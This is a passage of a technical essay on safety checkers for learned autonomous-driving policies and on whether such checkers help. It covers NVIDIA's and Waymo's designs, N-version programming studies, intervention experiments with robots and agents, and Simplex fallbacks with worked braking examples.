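Ralf Herrtwich, who directs automotive software at NVIDIA in Germany, told the trade newsletter DVN (2026) that the classical stack acts as a filter. It receives the model's trajectories, including ones it would never have produced itself, and determines whether each is safe to drive. Herrtwich said that the classical stack always drives correctly but sometimes uncomfortably, so using it as a filter lets the car drive more smoothly than the classical stack would. Wu likewise said that the classical stack verifies the model's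 trajectories "at every frame", and added that software in the car compares the trajectories from both stacks.

These versions can lead to different actions. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the model proposes to cross the centre line and pass it, while the classical stack would wait. A filter would let the car pass if the oncoming lane is clear and the crossing is legal. A confidence-based evaluator might make the car wait even when passing is safe, because it rates the model as unreliable on that kind of street. A checker that required the two trajectories to be close would make the car wait every time. Wu didn't explain what the comparison measures, so his remark doesn't show that NVIDIA uses this last rule.

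The system may combine a confidence test with a filter. A diagram in a product brief from NVIDIA (2025) has the labels "Anomalies and Uncertainty" and "Safety Guardrails", and shows the car's controls receiving either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". The most natural reading is that a proposal must pass both tests and that the car follows one plan or the other, without blending them. But the brief is eight months older than Huang's keynote, so the design may have changed.

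NVIDIA's announcement, product brief and safety report give no confidence threshold and don't say whether the evaluator is itself a learned model. They also don't describe how the end-to-end model regains control after a rejection, or what the car does if the classical stack has no safe plan either.

The handover is the most serious gap. A classical stack that would have stayed behind the van may have to take over when the car is halfway across the centre line. Under the Simplex rule, the checker would accept the manoeuvre only if the classical stack could recover from every position the car might reach before the next decision. A trajectory that looks safe from start to finish can still fail this test, because an oncoming car may turn into the street while the CLA is passing.

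Timing is another difficulty. Wu said that a classical stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds to turn sensor input into a trajectory, while NVIDIA's current model takes less than 100. If the check has to wait for the classical stack's perception, it may evaluate a proposed trajectory using outdated information about the road. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 4.5 metres in 300 milliseconds. However, checking a trajectory should be quicker than planning one, and Wu was speaking of classical stacks in general.

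### Waymo's trajectory checker

Waymo also starts with a large learned model. Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes two networks that interpret the car's surroundings. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and the other uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes. Both feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A smaller version of this model runs in the car, and a separate "validation layer" verifies its trajectories.

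Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the layer in more detail. The layer checks every trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques. Neither post describes a second program that drives, so the layer checks proposed trajectories without a deterministic reference algorithm.

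The checker could still do some checks with simple arithmetic. If the tyres can brake the car at no more than 8 m/s², any trajectory that needs braking at 10 m/s² is impossible. Judging whether a path risks a collision is harder, because it can depend on what a cyclist will do next. A learned model may predict this better than a hand-written formula. But an engineer can't work out such a model's answer in advance by reading it, and being able to do that was the main attraction of a deterministic reference.

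It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent but doesn't specify which inputs it receives separately. According to the December post, the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the onboard layer relies on those signals, a network that fails to detect a pedestrian could cause errors in both the proposed trajectory and the check. The shared model does help with checking, because it outputs explicit objects and road features that the checker can test a trajectory against.

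Waymo doesn't give a rejection rate in either post, or explain what the car does after a rejection. The car could try another trajectory from the same model, continue with one that passed earlier, as in Black-Box Simplex, or stop, which might be fine on a quiet street but dangerous on a freeway.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended the extra layer in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they couldn't meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. He argued that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car can't simply try again after a bad answer. His account is relevant because Waymo has tried both approaches, but neither the interview nor the August post includes the test results. Axios also points out that stricter safety standards would favour Waymo, because newer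 rivals have less driving data to help them meet those standards.

### The argument for one network

Hand-written rules cover the situations that programmers anticipated, but cars keep encountering others. One of Waymo's examples is a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a trajectory past the fire could satisfy the physical limits and the traffic laws, but the car should turn round or take another route. Another example is a police officer directing traffic at a collision. If the officer waves cars through a red light, a checker that enforces the light would block the correct action. Programmers can write an exception for officers, but then they need others for roadworkers and broken signals.

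Wayve is a British company that supplies driving software to car makers. According to Training Data's podcast listing (2025), its chief executive, Alex Kendall, founded it in 2017 to replace the hand-engineered stack with end-to-end learning, and its system can adapt to new cities and vehicles within weeks. In the interview, Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall argued that Wayve has to "amortize our costs over one large intelligence" because it can't build a separate network for every application. Arm's notes to a podcast about Wayve contrast this kind of learning with "brittle rule-based systems".

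A single network can also keep information that a chain of components would lose. As Se explains, the planner in a modular stack receives a simplified description of the scene. If the perception component has to label a shape on the road as either a bag or a dog, the planner may get no indication that the label was uncertain. An end-to-end network can preserve that uncertainty and slow the car a little. Passengers may notice the difference too. In an interview reported by Hawkins in *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, Wu said that end-to-end models take speed bumps and lane changes without feeling mechanical.

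NVIDIA and Waymo accept much of this argument. In its August post, Waymo criticises "brittle human priors" and says the specialised modules that the industry relied on early were impossible to maintain at scale. Huang argued at CES that nobody can collect every possible driving scenario, so a car has to reason about rare ones by breaking them into familiar parts.

Rare situations are therefore a strong reason not to let hand-written rules drive the car, but a weaker reason to remove a rule-based veto. A checker doesn't need rules for handling a burning vehicle, as long as it doesn't block a model that can handle one. The officer at the red light is a better objection, because there the veto itself is the mistake, but how much this matters depends on how often such cases occur. Kendall's point about cost also counts more against NVIDIA's design than Waymo's, since a checker that can drive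 requires a second driving system.

The CLA shows that an end-to-end model can have a checker, so a company that promotes such a model may also use one. Hawkins writes that Tesla relies exclusively on end-to-end networks, and Axios describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. These descriptions cover how the car chooses its path but don't establish whether another program can limit or veto that choice.

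Tesla's cars do have at least one simple safeguard, automatic emergency braking, which can override whoever is driving. It is covered by the ratings of Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety assessor, and the Model 3 and Model Y were among the top performers in 2025, according to International Fleet World's *Five safest cars tested by Euro NCAP in 2025 revealed*. The ratings don't show how much authority this braking has while Tesla's network is in control. This matters more now that some of the cars have no human supervisor on board. Tesla eliminated safety drivers in Miami in July 2026, according to The Information's *Tesla Eliminates Miami Safety Drivers, Nvidia Teams Up With Rival* (2026).

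### What the fleet record can show

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are good evidence about the safety of the whole vehicle. In December, at well over 100 million miles, Waymo reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. But besides a validation layer, the cars have lidar, detailed maps and a driving model trained on an enormous amount of data. Because the comparison is with human drivers, it doesn't show how the same car would have done without that layer.

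The CLA's safety award is weaker evidence about a checker. Euro NCAP named the car its best performer of 2025, and NVIDIA says its software contributed to the score. The score is a weighted sum over four areas, two of which measure how well the car protects adults and children in a crash. Tesla's result was also close, and Euro NCAP's secretary general described "a close-run competition" in autotrade.ie's *Euro NCAP names Best-in-Class cars tested in 2025*.

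The timing also makes the award a poor test of the two-stack design. In January 2026, Huang said that NVIDIA's first self-driving car would reach European roads in the second quarter. Euro NCAP had already rated the CLA by then. The award reflects functions such as emergency braking, which NVIDIA counts among its guardrails, but it is unlikely to reflect how well the evaluator chooses between the two stacks.

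Similarly, NVIDIA's certificates are useful evidence of careful engineering, but they don't measure how often the checker blocks a dangerous trajectory or a harmless one. The German testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's operating system and development processes, and TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems.

Herrtwich told DVN that the classical stack filters out "perhaps 2 per cent" and that the share should fall to 0.2% after a few more versions. He was estimating in conversation and didn't define what he was counting. If the model produced ten trajectories a second and the filter blocked 2% of them, that would be 720 rejections an hour, though many might belong to the same few incidents. If he meant 2% of traffic situations, there would be far fewer. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the rejected trajectories would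 have caused harm.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is also informal. An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins in December 2025 that the company had tested its system against Tesla's and found comparable numbers of driver takeovers, with each system sometimes doing better. This doesn't suggest a large benefit from NVIDIA's second stack in everyday driving. But the cars also differed in their sensors and models, and takeovers are a poor measure of rare disasters. A checker could prevent one serious crash in a million miles and still lead to more takeovers because it annoys drivers.

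Individual incidents are hard to interpret without internal records. During Se's ride, the CLA occasionally hesitated or braked for no visible reason. The classical stack might have rejected a good trajectory, or the end-to-end model might have proposed the braking. Hawkins mentions Waymo robotaxis that blocked intersections during a blackout in San Francisco, but doesn't identify which part of the system stopped them. An incident report could settle such questions if it listed each proposal, the checker's decision and the action the car took.

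### Data that would isolate the checker

Running the same cars with and without the checker would test it directly, but on public roads this would be dangerous and slow. Suppose the cars had one serious crash per 10 million miles without the checker and half as many with it. Over 200 million miles each, the length of Waymo's whole driverless record, the two groups would have about 20 and 10 crashes. If the checker did nothing, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so even this much driving might not show whether the checker had halved the number of serious crashes.

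Simulation is more practical. A company could reconstruct the scene for every trajectory that its checker rejected on the road, then run it once with the rejected trajectory and once with the action the car took instead. The simulated road users would have to react to the car, because replaying their recorded paths can produce crashes that real drivers would have avoided. Waymo and NVIDIA already use simulators of this kind. They could publish the number of collisions, hard-braking events and completed trips for both versions, and the number of rejections per thousand miles.

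However, the simulator may make the same errors as the driving model, because Waymo builds its driver, simulator and automated critic on the same foundation model. An outside team should therefore check a sample of the results against the original sensor recordings.

A fleet that drives with a single network could provide better evidence about false rejections. Its operator could install a checker that records its decisions but can't affect the car, then look at what happened after each trajectory it would have rejected. The operator should count whole incidents, because a network that replans several times a second may correct a bad trajectory before the car has followed much of it. If nearly all the rejections preceded uneventful driving, letting the checker intervene would add little except delays. If they often preceded collisions or emergency takeovers, there would be a strong case for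 letting it intervene.

The same recordings could help engineers choose between NVIDIA's design and Waymo's. Engineers could give the same proposed trajectories to a classical stack and a learned checker, then count the dangerous ones each misses. A second driving system would be worth adding if it caught dangers the learned checker missed, or if it could bring the car to safety when the checker could only reject the proposed trajectory.

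## What a disagreement shows, and whether intervening helps

A log of rejected proposals shows how often a learned policy and its checker disagree, but not which of them was wrong. In a decision with two options and one right answer, such as whether to go or wait, a disagreement means exactly one program is wrong. Which one is more likely to be wrong depends on how often each makes mistakes.

Suppose a learned policy and a reference algorithm both make the same 10,000 decisions. The policy is wrong in 10% of them and the reference in 4%. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one program doesn't make a mistake by the other any more or less likely. The policy alone is wrong in 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.96 = 960 decisions, and the reference alone in 10,000 × 0.90 × 0.04 = 360. They disagree 1,320 times, and the policy is wrong in 73% of those cases. Further training then cuts the policy's error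 rate to 1%:

| | Policy wrong in 10% | Policy wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the policy is wrong | 960 | 96 |
| Only the reference is wrong | 360 | 396 |
| Both are wrong, so they agree | 40 | 4 |
| Disagreements | 1,320 | 492 |
| Share of disagreements where the policy is wrong | 73% | 20% |
| Total errors if the policy always decides | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total errors if the reference wins every disagreement | 400 | 400 |

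A checker that always uses the reference's action makes the reference's 400 errors in both cases. This prevents 600 errors when the policy is poor but adds 300 when the policy is good. Overriding the policy becomes harmful once its error rate falls below the reference's. An operator could easily miss this change, because disagreements become rarer as the policy improves.

The rule may still be worthwhile if errors by the policy are more harmful than errors by the reference. With the better policy, following the reference avoids 96 errors by the policy and accepts 396 by the reference, so it reduces total harm if a policy error is more than about 4.1 times as harmful. Another option is to favour the safer action instead of a particular program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that Swedish State Railways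 ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the lights red whenever they differed.

### Errors that both programs share

Designers of such paired systems often assumed that programs written separately would fail independently, and some treated agreement between two programs as proof that the output was correct. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 programs, nine by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. The students worked alone from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of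 a program they had already tested heavily.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs also failed on all 323.

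Some of the students had made the same mistakes. To test whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one program checked for an angle of 0 degrees but not for 180 degrees, which also means a straight line. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

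Each test had 241 yes-or-no results, so two programs could fail on the same input in different ways, and comparing them would then reveal a problem. A go-or-wait decision has only one wrong answer, so two programs that are both wrong always agree. In the example with error rates of 10% and 4%, suppose the policy and the reference algorithm are both wrong in 300 decisions instead of 40. They then disagree only 800 times, and the policy is wrong in 88% of those cases. A disagreement is now stronger evidence against the policy, but 3.3% of the agreed decisions are wrong, up from 0.5%.

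Critics blamed the result on the students' development methods and argued that a stricter process would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson reply, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities used a stricter method and also found that failures were not independent. They add that they had rejected independence only for one problem, and had not claimed that running several programs was useless.

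A repeat of the experiment supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI coding agents given the original specification produced 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different model or programming language often didn't prevent this error.

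Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program with 10,469 failures. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

A learned policy and a hand-written rule may share fewer errors than these programs did, since gaps in training data and a programmer's misunderstanding are different causes of error. But the two often read the same sensors, and a policy trained on the reference's own decisions can copy its mistakes. An operator relying on agreement should measure shared errors against a trusted record of the right answers.

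### Disagreement without an error

Many decisions have several good answers. A driver behind a cyclist on a narrow road can slow down and follow, or overtake with plenty of room. If three trajectories are equally acceptable and two programs each choose one at random, they will disagree two thirds of the time even though neither has made a mistake.

This makes distance from a single reference path a poor measure of driving quality, as Waymo researchers explain in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on rare road situations. They asked expert raters to score, from 0 to 10, three possible five-second trajectories for a scene, and they judge a model's proposal by how closely it matches the trajectories the raters preferred. A fixed rule can also be too strict. Driving partly off the road is normally a serious fault, but it may be the right way to avoid an emergency.

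Ordinary driving logs don't contain these alternatives, because they record only what the driver did. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, note that this leaves other feasible choices without a quality label. They generate alternatives by bending the recorded path and score each one in simulation. A checker could use the same method to accept a proposal that differs from the reference's but scores just as well. However, their simulation replays recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the new path.

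Two programs can disagree without either being in error, even when the specification allows only one answer. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) shows that programs which compare rounded numbers can't be guaranteed to reach consistent results. If a thermostat has to lower its setpoint at 22.8°C, one program may average the sensor readings to 22.7999 and another to 22.8001. Both averages are correct to within rounding, but only the second program lowers the setpoint.

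### Stopping when the data leave a choice open

A disagreement can be useful even when it doesn't show which program is wrong, because it can show that the training data don't determine what to do. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) uses this idea in SeqRejectron, an algorithm for a policy that learns by copying an expert. The learner has full demonstrations from a training environment, but from the new environment it has only recordings of the situations the expert encountered, without the expert's actions. For example, dashcam video from another city shows the road but not the steering commands.

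Several policies may fit the demonstrations perfectly. SeqRejectron lets one of them act and uses a small set of the others as validators. The policy continues until a validator would choose a different action, then stops. Suppose all the demonstrations took place on dry roads. One policy that fits them brakes at the same distance on any surface, while another brakes earlier on snow. They first disagree at a snowy junction, where the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either. The validators come from the same demonstrations as the policy they check, so SeqRejectron doesn't use a reference algorithm.

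Ideally, the validators would disagree with the acting policy before it departs from what the expert would do, but it is unknown which candidate matches the expert. If nine validators and one more candidate are drawn at random from the same distribution, each of the ten is equally likely to disagree with the acting policy first, so the chance that the extra candidate does so before any of the validators is at most one in ten. Goel and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to show that some way of drawing the validators roughly meets this bound for every candidate, including the one that matches the expert.

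Their main theorem for deterministic policies makes two promises, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. In the training environment, the policy stops early in at most a fraction 2*Z*/*m* of runs, where *m* is the number of full demonstrations. In the new environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's, under the same stopping rule, by at most

*C* × [η + √(2η*Z*/*n*) + 3*Z*/*n*],

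leaving out a small term for computational error. Here *C* is the highest possible cost of a run, *n* is the number of recordings from the new environment and η is a tolerance that the designer chooses. The remaining quantity is

*Z* = (number of validators + 1) × ln(number of candidate policies) + ln(5/δ).

With a million candidates, 100,000 recordings of each kind and δ = 0.05, the paper's choice of η gives 189 validators. The policy then stops early in at most 5.3% of training runs, and its excess cost in the new environment is at most about 22% of *C*. The number of steps in a run affects the formula's result only through *C* and the set of candidates. If a designer checked each step separately, the data required would grow with the square of the number of steps.

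The theorem doesn't limit how often the policy stops in the new environment, so a policy that always stopped there immediately would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover what happens after the stop, which matters a great deal for a car in a fast lane. For policies that choose actions at random, Goel and colleagues give another bound that covers the whole run, but it requires the expert to take over, and few systems have a fallback as good as the expert.

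The theorem also assumes that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly. If the best candidate differs from the expert in some fraction of runs, a further result adds a term to both bounds that grows with the square root of that fraction. A mismatch in 1% of runs can therefore add on the order of 10% to each bound.

Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated moon lander that had learned to land in calm air and then had to land in wind. With only three validators and a suitable threshold, the lander rarely handed control to the expert in calm air but did so much more often in wind. They selected the validators with a shortcut instead of the method in the proof, so the test supports the general approach more than the theorem.

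### When a good alarm makes things worse

Even a correct alarm helps only if the intervention improves the outcome. Let *p* be the failure rate without intervention, *r* the share of failures that become successes with it, and *d* the share of successes that become failures. The success rate changes by

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

so intervening helps only if *p* is above *d*/(*r* + *d*). If it rescues 30% of failures and spoils 10% of successes, the system has to be failing more than a quarter of the time to begin with.

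Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether intervening helps in *The Intervention Paradox*, using language-model agents and a critic that predicted their failures. Given one failing and one successful example, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. The interventions either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, they reduced one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% or lower. On household tasks in a simulator, where the agents nearly always failed, they raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% at best.

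In a pilot on the household tasks, the interventions appeared to rescue 12% of failures and spoil 56% of successes. Those rates are hard to interpret because an agent that varies its actions may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next without any intervention. The agent's success rate in the pilot was 10.7%. If every attempt had that chance independently, a second attempt with no intervention would "rescue" 10.7% of failures and "spoil" 89.3% of successes. The net change in success is still meaningful, but the number of rescues is meaningful only when compared with the number that happen without intervention.

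### A learned corrector against a scripted retreat

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made that count for a simulated robot in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*. A large pretrained model controlled the robot's arms using camera images and written instructions. For each of four tasks, they used 324 seeds, numbers that fix the starting scene, and repeated each seed three times, for 972 comparisons per task and 3,888 in all. In each comparison, the model ran alone, with the intervention, and alone again as a control.

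In Sheng and colleagues' tests, three unassisted runs from the same seed gave different outcomes for 39–60% of seeds, depending on the task. The simulator was deterministic, and when they also fixed the model's random choices, all 100 seeds they checked gave the same outcome three times. So for a policy that samples its actions, comparing runs under identical conditions, as REGUARD does for network controllers, isn't enough to show that an intervention caused a different result.

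A monitor triggered the intervention when a run had lasted longer than successful runs normally do and the arms had almost stopped moving. A small neural network, the learned corrector, then moved the arms for 40 steps and returned control to the model. It had learned from 116 rescues by a conventional planner that could read the exact position of everything in the simulator. The simpler alternative was a script that used the same 40 steps to move the arms back to where they had been 120 steps earlier. The script is deterministic but can't do the task, so it is a fallback rather than a reference algorithm.

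The corrector clearly helped on only one of the four tasks, hitting a block with a hammer, where the success rate rose by 13.5 percentage points from 54%. Of the runs that had failed on that task, 63.5% succeeded with the corrector, but 43.2% also succeeded when rerun without it, so about two thirds of these recoveries would probably have happened anyway. Of the runs that had succeeded, 29.1% failed with the corrector, compared with 36.8% when rerun without it. On the other three tasks, the success rate changed by between −0.8 and +2.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

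On the hammer task, Sheng and colleagues compared several interventions:

| Intervention | Change in success rate | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, then learned corrector | +13.5 points | 972 |
| Monitor, then scripted retreat | +14.9 points | 972 |
| Fixed timer, then scripted retreat | +15.3 points | 972 |
| Pausing the arms | under 2 points | 324 |
| The same fixed movement every time | under 2 points | 324 |
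| Conventional planner takes over | about −15 points | 324 |

The retreat therefore did about as well as the corrector, even when a timer replaced the monitor. A second round of tests again found no difference. Sheng and colleagues don't call the two equivalent, because the results didn't consistently meet the 5-point margin they had set in advance. But they had tuned the corrector and not the retreat script, so a designer has little reason to prefer the more complicated corrector here.

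The planner's result suggests that handing control to a conventional program with better information may not help. This evidence is weaker than the other results because Sheng and colleagues didn't save the individual comparisons for that test. The retreat can also do harm. On one of the object-placing tasks, it spoiled 12.6 points more successful runs than a plain rerun did, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 24 points.

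These results come from one model in one simulator, with a clear benefit on only one task. The corrector also had no camera, and some of its training rescues were themselves retreats, which may explain why the two methods performed alike. A corrector that could see the scene might do better, and so might starting again. Sheng and colleagues calculate that detecting each failure, resetting the scene and retrying once would add about 19.9 points on the hammer task. That is a good option for a robot in a test cell, but not when the failure can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a glass.

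They recommend a few hundred paired runs before deployment, while Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 tasks. The robot results support the larger number. On an object-rotation task, the corrector looked harmful after 324 comparisons, but after 972 its net effect was close to zero. Without the corrector, the success rate on the hammer task varied by 14.5 points across eleven rounds with the same seeds and code, so comparing against last month's success rate could make ordinary variation look like a benefit.

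A plain rerun controls for luck but not for the effect of being interrupted. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) controlled for interruption in a test of written instructions that appear when a coding agent is about to repeat a known kind of mistake. Agents succeeded in 61% of attempts with these instructions, 36% with generic advice at the same moments, and 39% with neither. This suggests that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the interruption. But the company that makes the instructions ran the study, each group had only 28 attempts, and the estimated advantage over generic advice ranged from 7 to 46 points.

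## When the reference algorithm is incomplete

A checker can improve on a learned policy's proposal only if it has something better to use instead, and every hand-designed algorithm has situations in which it can't supply that. It may give no answer, rely on a false assumption about the world, be more cautious than necessary, answer too late, or miss something that the learned policy can see. The consequences depend on what the checker does with the proposal:

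| Defect in the reference | Accept the proposal | Reject it and use the reference | Blend the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | The proposal runs unchecked | Nothing runs unless there is a separate fallback | There is nothing to blend |
| False assumption | An unsafe proposal may pass the check | The replacement may be unsafe too | Part of the error reaches the equipment |
| Excessive caution | Performance stays high | The system loses safe, useful actions | The system loses some performance |
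| Late answer | The proposal runs on time but unchecked | The equipment waits or gets an outdated action | The mixture combines actions meant for different moments |
| Blindness | The policy can respond to what it sees | The checker cancels the response | The mixture weakens the response |

The UK flight-plan software that shut itself down could not produce a result for one unusual plan. A reference algorithm can also fail to produce a result because its requirements conflict. Jäger and colleagues note that a safety filter may find no safe correction when the limits on the motors are incompatible with the safety constraints. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components report "unknown" or a degraded status when they can't give a reliable result, and a reference algorithm should do the same. Otherwise a checker might treat a missing braking command as zero and let the car keep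 moving.

A late answer can be dangerous even if it was correct for the moment the sensors measured. In the car example, the checker accepts holding 20 m/s at a gap of 45 metres. If the check takes 0.3 seconds, the car has already moved 6 metres when the accepted half-second begins. When that half-second ends, only 29 metres remain, but the car needs 33.3 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. Requiring an extra 6 metres of gap would prevent this, but only if the delay never exceeds 0.3 seconds.

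Gaps in what the reference can detect matter most when the checker always chooses the reference's action. Suppose a policy that uses cameras detects a child about to step into the road and outputs braking at 6 m/s², while a reference that uses only lidar detects nothing and outputs a constant speed. Choosing the reference's action cancels the braking. Averaging the two actions gives braking at 3 m/s², which doubles the stopping distance of a car travelling at 20 m/s from 33.3 to 66.7 metres. A Simplex checker would let the policy brake, because it tests only whether the car remains recoverable.

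Offline comparisons against a poor reference also miss losses, so REGUARD's bound on the regret its search can miss includes the reference's shortfall.

### A braking rule on a wet road

The rule for the stopped obstacle assumed that the car can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road it might manage only 3 m/s². If it holds 20 m/s for another half-second, it covers 10 metres and then needs 66.7 metres to stop, or 76.7 metres in all. The checker still accepts this at a gap of 45 metres. When the fallback takes over, 35 metres remain, and the speed at impact is

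√(20² − 2 × 3 × 35) = √190 ≈ 13.8 m/s,

or about 50 km/h.

Rejecting the proposal at 45 metres would not have prevented the crash. The fallback would have started braking half a second earlier and hit the obstacle at 11.4 m/s, and a blend of the two actions would have hit it at a speed between that and the policy's impact speed. The checker and the fallback rely on the same wrong number, so the checker hands over control too late for the fallback to avoid the obstacle. The induction proof is still valid, but its assumption about the fallback is false on this road.

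A designer could always assume the wet-road braking rate of 3 m/s². The checker would then accept holding 20 m/s only at gaps of 76.7 metres or more, which avoids the crash. On a dry road, however, it would reject this action at gaps between 43.3 and 76.7 metres, where it is safe. This range of false rejections widens with speed, and at 30 m/s it runs from 90 to 165 metres. If the rule also has to cover ice on which the car brakes at only 1 m/s², the smallest accepted gap at 20 m/s is 210 metres.

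A less wasteful rule would use the lowest braking rate that fits the current evidence. If the car can brake at 4.5 m/s² on a damp road, it needs a gap of 54.4 metres to hold 20 m/s. When the evidence shows only that the road is dry or damp, the checker can use that gap instead of 76.7 metres. But the safety argument then depends on the road sensor too, and if the sensor reports a wet road as dry, the car again crashes at 13.8 m/s.

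### Several fallbacks for different conditions

The delivery robot built by Jäger and colleagues already adjusts its recoverable set to the curvature of the path, and it can also choose between fallbacks. The team compared 24 versions of a simple steering rule, which took about 100 minutes each to verify, and kept two as fallbacks. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more positions, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s. The checker accepts a proposal if either fallback could recover from the result. During a recovery, it can start with the slower fallback and switch to the faster one when that becomes safe.

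To test this in simulation, the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per design. With both fallbacks, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from its path when the checker intervened, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slower fallback and 0.39 with only the faster one. Adding a second fallback therefore let the main controller stray only a few centimetres further before the checker intervened. The robot stayed within the 1-metre limit in every run.

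The real robot also had wheel slip and motor delays, which the proof's equations leave out. When the checker predicted only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead, the robot strayed 5.4 to 11.4 metres from its path, depending on the fallback and the curve. Predicting 0.5 seconds ahead kept it within 0.94 metres with either fallback alone. With both fallbacks, it exceeded the 1-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions, all when the checker switched directly to the faster fallback. Only predicting 0.75 seconds ahead kept every design within the limit.

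An extra fallback can therefore make a system less safe when the model is wrong, because each additional switch relies on another prediction. The longer horizon fixed this by making the checker intervene earlier, but this removed some of the freedom the second fallback was meant to add.

Choosing by context also requires a reliable estimate of the context. The robot estimates curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on its path. Sensor noise caused unnecessary interventions when the fit used 5 points on each side. Using 30 made the estimate steadier but could make a sharp bend look gentler than it was. The team used 30 on the physical robot, accepting some risk of missing a bend to avoid unnecessary interventions.

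In a final test on an urban track, the two fallbacks protected a learned controller with a horizon of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, with about one short intervention per run. This shows the design works in ordinary driving, but three runs are too few to reveal rare failures.

### Giving the safety program learned information

Adding fallbacks doesn't help if they all lack the relevant information. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars, has this problem. It uses a hand-designed lidar program to detect obstacles that the car's neural network misses. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Designers can use this to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program has no lane information,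 so the car may make an emergency stop for an obstacle it would have passed safely.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the lidar program use the lane boundaries that the neural network detects. It then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away. To test the design in a driving simulator, they recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the network had missed it. Each system had ten runs in each situation:

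| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| With the lidar program | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With the lidar program and lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information therefore removed most of the needless stops without causing a collision. The price is that the safety program now depends partly on the network it is meant to check. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let *a* be the chance that the lane error causes an unsafe action by itself, *b* the chance that the missed obstacle does so if no safety program catches it, and *c* the chance that the lane error misleads the safety program. The chance of an unsafe action is then

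- *a* with an independent safety program,
- *a* + (1 − *a*) × *b* × *c* if the program uses the lane information,
- *a* + (1 − *a*) × *b* with no safety program.

If *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.5, these come to 20%, 56% and 92%.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the formal guarantee is unchanged, because the original design guaranteed safety only when obstacle detection was the sole fault. This is correct, but the original design also gave some protection beyond that guarantee. If the network misses a parked lorry and also misplaces the lane boundary, the original design would brake for the lorry, while the new one might place the lorry in the next lane and only release the accelerator.

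How often both faults occur together therefore matters. The proof requires that neither kind of detection use the other's output and that the safety program use nothing the obstacle detector relies on. But in the test system, a single end-to-end network produced both outputs from the same cameras and lidar. Glare or heavy rain could corrupt both outputs at once, just as independently written programs can fail on the same difficult input. The simulations assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles, so they measured the benefit of sharing information but not the added risk.

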